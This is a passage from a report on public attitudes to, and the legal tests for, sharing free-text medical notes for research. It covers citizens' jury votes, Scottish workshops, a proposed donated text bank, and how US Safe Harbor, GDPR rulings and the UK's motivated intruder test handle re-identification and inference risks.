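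In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence for several days, question experts and then vote. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (Ford, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a jury of 18 people from around Brighton that met for three days. The organisers chose them from 227 applicants to match England's mix of sex, age, ethnicity and education, and the range of public views on sharing medical records. They excluded health professionals and specialists in law or information governance, because other jurors might have deferred to them. The jurors tried to anonymise a record themselves and heard from five neutral experts, a researcher who argued for sharing, and a confidentiality campaigner who argued for caution.

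They then voted on the case of Tom, a fictional 43-year-old with signs of diabetes who later begins to hear voices. A university asks for his records and those of similar patients.

| Records requested | Share | Share only if patients can opt out | Share only if patients opt in | Do not share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes about diabetes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text about diabetes | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
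| Free text about hearing voices | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Unconditional support fell by half when the request changed from codes to text, but the jurors who shifted favoured an opt-out rather than refusal. The jurors voted the same way on mental health text as on diabetes text, although people in earlier studies had regarded mental health data as especially sensitive. At the end, six jurors strongly supported using free text for research and the other 12 were fairly supportive.

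After the jurors had heard the evidence, the organisers repeated a general question about sharing medical records. Seven jurors had become more willing and five had become less willing. Nobody ended up unwilling, so those five must all have moved from "very" to "fairly" willing.

A jury of 18 is too small to rule out substantial opposition. Even if the jurors had been a random sample, a result with no votes against sharing would be compatible with about 15% of equally well-informed people opposing it. Three jurors thought the information they received favoured the use of free text. The jury supported sharing partly because it considered the risk of re-identification low "if proper procedures are followed", but the experts could not tell the jurors how likely re-identification was.

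### Workshops in Scotland and a donated text bank

The *Final Public Involvement and Engagement report* (2023) from DARE UK, a research programme on the secure use of sensitive data, describes workshops with 22 people in Edinburgh and 17 in Aberdeen. After an online introduction, each group spent half a day discussing examples of privacy risks in medical notes. The polling company Ipsos then surveyed a representative sample of 1,030 Scottish adults.

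The workshop participants wanted decisions about indirect identifiers to depend on the research. They thought a custodian could almost always remove the description of an unusual tattoo. They were less sure about the ages of a patient's children, which a study might need exactly or only as a range. Similarly, "ferry pilot" could become "transport worker" in a study of tumour genetics but would have to stay in a study of engine fumes. Participants wanted specialists to help make these decisions and a record of each one that people could inspect. Dunbar (2024), in *Semi-Automated Risk Assessment (SARA)*, adds that they wanted custodians to turn some details into codes so that researchers would not lose them.

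In both the workshops and the survey, people preferred a combination of software and human checking to either alone. But the organisers did not ask how much error people would accept, and they list this as a question for future work. A hospital therefore cannot use the results to decide whether software that finds 95% of identifiers is good enough.

In *Understanding Views Around the Creation of a Consented, Donated Databank of Clinical*, Fitzpatrick, Dobson and colleagues (2023) asked about a different arrangement, in which patients would donate their notes for developing language-processing software. They held 90-minute online focus groups with 61 people: 24 patients and members of the public, 10 clinicians, 14 members of information governance and ethics committees, and 13 language-processing researchers. All four groups strongly favoured the idea.

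Before the discussions, 46 participants said how they would feel about donating their own data. Thirty were comfortable, 13 were unsure and three were uncomfortable. The three uncomfortable participants were all among the 17 patients and members of the public who answered. Only five language-processing researchers answered, and four of them were unsure. Five people are too few to show a pattern, but their answers don't support the idea that people worry less once they understand the technology.

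Patients generally opposed giving technology and drug companies access. The other groups were more open to it if the companies met the bank's standards and the public benefited. Participants considered insurers, lawyers and government organisations unsuitable for access.

They also expected donors to be disproportionately white and middle class, with fewer people who had rare diseases or sensitive histories. Asking for consent could therefore leave the ferry pilot out of the bank and make software trained on it less reliable for patients like him. Participants with rare diseases did not want privacy concerns to block research on their conditions.

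### How far volunteers represent other patients

The people in these studies probably differ from most patients. Fitzpatrick and colleagues included only members of the public who already knew something about the use of free text in research. The Scottish organisers wanted eight participants without educational qualifications but found only one, and they recruited 16 with degrees or professional qualifications instead of the planned 12. The Brighton jurors had answered an advertisement for three days' paid work. People who distrust the health service may also be less likely to volunteer for any of these studies.

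The discussions also changed people's views. Some Scottish participants became more positive, while others narrowed the range of data they would be comfortable sharing. The results show what people may accept after hours of explanation, so they are not evidence of what a patient expects when a doctor types a note. Understanding Patient Data's *Health Data Security* (2025), a review of research and media coverage, found that little is known about how well the British public understands health data security.

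Support also depends on who receives the data. In a survey summarised in Understanding Patient Data's *Public Attitudes 2021 2024* (2024), most people were comfortable sharing health data with the National Health Service and university researchers, but far fewer were comfortable sharing it with companies. The Brighton jury did not consider commercial uses, so its votes are not evidence of support for selling notes to a drug company.

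### The harms people fear

People worry that disclosure could lead to identity theft or to losing a job, a pension or affordable insurance. In their 2025 review, Ford and colleagues also list stigma from clinical staff, embarrassment in the community, and the exposure of sexual preferences, reproductive choices or a child's parentage to a spouse or employer.

Other harms do not require a successful attack. The Brighton jurors feared that patients who thought their data were unsafe would withhold facts from their doctors. If the ferry pilot hides his HIV from a surgeon because he has heard that the hospital shares its notes, his care may suffer even if nobody identifies him. Some people also fear discrimination against whole groups. An insurer that learned from a study that ferry pilots often have lung disease could charge all of them more.

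Ford and colleagues expect the harm to fall more heavily on minority groups, whose members may be easier to identify and are often disadvantaged in other ways. The experiments in earlier sections are consistent with this. De-identification software trained on American names missed more identifiers typical of other languages, and patients on Medicaid were over-represented among those most exposed to membership inference. Even when the average risk seems acceptable, the risk may therefore be much higher for the people disclosure would harm most.

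Compensation is hard for patients to obtain because they have to show harm. In a case against the Austrian postal service, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a breach of data protection law does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. Ford and colleagues note that British courts have reached similar conclusions. Matt Dinerstein met the same obstacle in his American suit over the notes given to Google.

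### American law: could someone identify the patient?

Both American methods of de-identification concern whether someone can identify a patient. Safe Harbor requires removing a list of identifiers and having no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient. Expert Determination requires the risk of identification to be "very small".

Both tests can miss attribute disclosure. When the employer has two matching notes, an expert could correctly report a low chance of picking the pilot's own note and still overlook that both notes reveal HIV.

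Membership inference is harder to classify. Someone who shows that a clinic's model was trained on the pilot's letters has, in a sense, identified him as a subject of the data. But HHS's guidance describes identification as matching a distinctive record to a named source. This attacker starts with the name and may never see a record in the release. An expert could choose to test for membership, but HHS's description of the method doesn't clearly require it.

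### European law: who could identify the patient?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about a person if the holder or someone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". This test takes account of cost, time and available technology, so an attack that once took an investigator several days may become reasonably likely when an AI agent can attempt it for a few dollars. European regulators' 2014 guidance on anonymisation goes further than the American tests. It considers whether someone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about a person, including through attribute disclosure.

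In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified whose means of identification matter. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned written comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected from a bank's shareholders and creditors. The Board replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, objected that the Board had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their data.

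The Court held that coded data can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could trace them to their writers. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it could realistically identify the writers, including by combining the comments with other information. But the Court judged the duty to inform people from the Board's position when it collected the comments, so the Board had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

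Under this ruling, the pilot's note could be personal data for his hospital but not for a university that has no key and no realistic way to identify him. Removing the key may not be enough for free text, because the university might identify him from his job, his island and a newspaper story. The hospital would still have to tell patients who receives their data, which is close to the openness the Brighton jurors wanted.

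The European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. According to Millendorf, in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the proposal would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data. Under the change, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could.

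Member states' governments rejected this change. A compromise text deleted it in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which is critical of the GDPR. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament must also agree to any change, and the campaign group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). Keeping the definition would not reverse *EDPS v SRB*, because the Court was interpreting the existing law.

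### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that privacy law can apply to a model trained on personal data, even if the model contains no list of patients. Such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of each of two things is "insignificant": that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must take into account the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

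The Board advises regulators to examine how a developer chose the training data, limited memorisation and tested the model. The tests it lists include membership inference, attribute inference and the reproduction of training text. Together they cover the threats to patients more fully than matching records to names. An attack that shows an HIV clinic treated the pilot reveals something about his health, even if the model never produces a sentence about him.

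The opinion does not give a number for "insignificant". The family-practice model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained would probably fail that test, since an attacker with appointment details could expose about a third of the training patients with HIV. Llemr is harder to judge because an attack on it did only slightly better than guessing. A regulator would also have to decide whether to judge a model by the average patient's risk or to fail it if a few patients are highly exposed, as in Knolle and colleagues' experiments.

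### Britain's motivated intruder

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office recommends the motivated intruder test. The tester imagines, or plays, a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data but starts with no knowledge of them. This intruder can search the internet, use libraries and public records, and make enquiries, but has no specialist hacking skills and does not commit crimes such as burglary.

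The test could detect the risk that a stranger identifies the ferry pilot through the island's newspaper, but it would miss the risk from his former crewmate if the tester strictly assumed an intruder with no prior knowledge. A tester who looked only for names would miss membership inference and attribute disclosure. The result also depends on the tester's tools, so a test from 2020 is poor evidence about the same notes now that an ordinary internet user can give the search to an AI agent.

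The table shows how directly each test addresses the three threats.

| Legal or regulatory test | Re-identification | Membership inference | Attribute disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Safe Harbor | Yes, through the list and "actual knowledge" | No separate test | Only if someone could also identify the patient |
| US Expert Determination | Yes, the risk must be "very small" | Not clearly required | Only if someone could also identify the patient |
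| EU test for released data | Yes, by means reasonably likely to be used | No separate test | Yes, in regulators' 2014 guidance |
| EU opinion on trained models | Yes, if the model reveals personal data | Yes, among the relevant attacks | Yes, among the relevant attacks |
| UK motivated intruder test | Yes, by an intruder without prior knowledge | No separate test | No separate test |

### The cost of keeping notes locked away

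Refusing to share notes can also harm patients, because researchers may miss information that was never coded. The Brighton jury paper gives an example from general practice, where a new diagnosis may appear only in a hospital letter that staff filed under the code "letter from specialist". A researcher who has only the codes may date the diagnosis too late or miss it.

British custodians have nonetheless become more cautious. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a major source of family doctors' records, used to give researchers de-identified text. Jones and colleagues report that it stopped doing so in 2013 on the Information Commissioner's advice and that its collection of text was destroyed, although the jury paper dates the end of the service to 2016. Many secure data environments exclude free text, according to DARE UK's *Next-Gen Catalysts*. At a public event in London in 2019,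 a representative of use MY data, a patients' movement that supports research, called the neglect of free text an "atrocious waste".

The size of the loss is uncertain. In 2020, the jury paper described evidence of public benefit from free-text research as sparse. *The Potential of Research Drawing on Clinical Free Text to Bring Benefits* later gathered British studies and proposed a website that would summarise the expected benefit of each. Expected benefits are a reason to allow research, but they do not show how many patients it has helped, so nobody can yet compare a measured benefit with a measured risk.

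The opposing view is that removing identifiers no longer justifies sharing notes without the patient's consent. Safe Harbor lets hospitals do this, which is reasonable only if the remaining text cannot be traced back to the patient. Jiang and colleagues' results and the success of AI agents both cast doubt on that assumption. Removing names has also never protected against membership inference.

This argument is weaker against research in secure data environments, where the operator can block outside data and withdraw access. Many supporters of free-text research, like the critics of "scrub and share", already accept that de-identification is not enough. Jones and colleagues, for example, want researchers to use more text but recommend treating de-identified notes as potentially identifiable and allowing access only in accredited secure environments. The two sides disagree more about notes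 that leave such environments, particularly when a company buys them.

A separate objection is that patients have no choice about sharing, and better software would not change that. When the 18 Brighton jurors voted on free text about diabetes, 14 would share it only if patients could opt out or had opted in, and Safe Harbor does not require either option.
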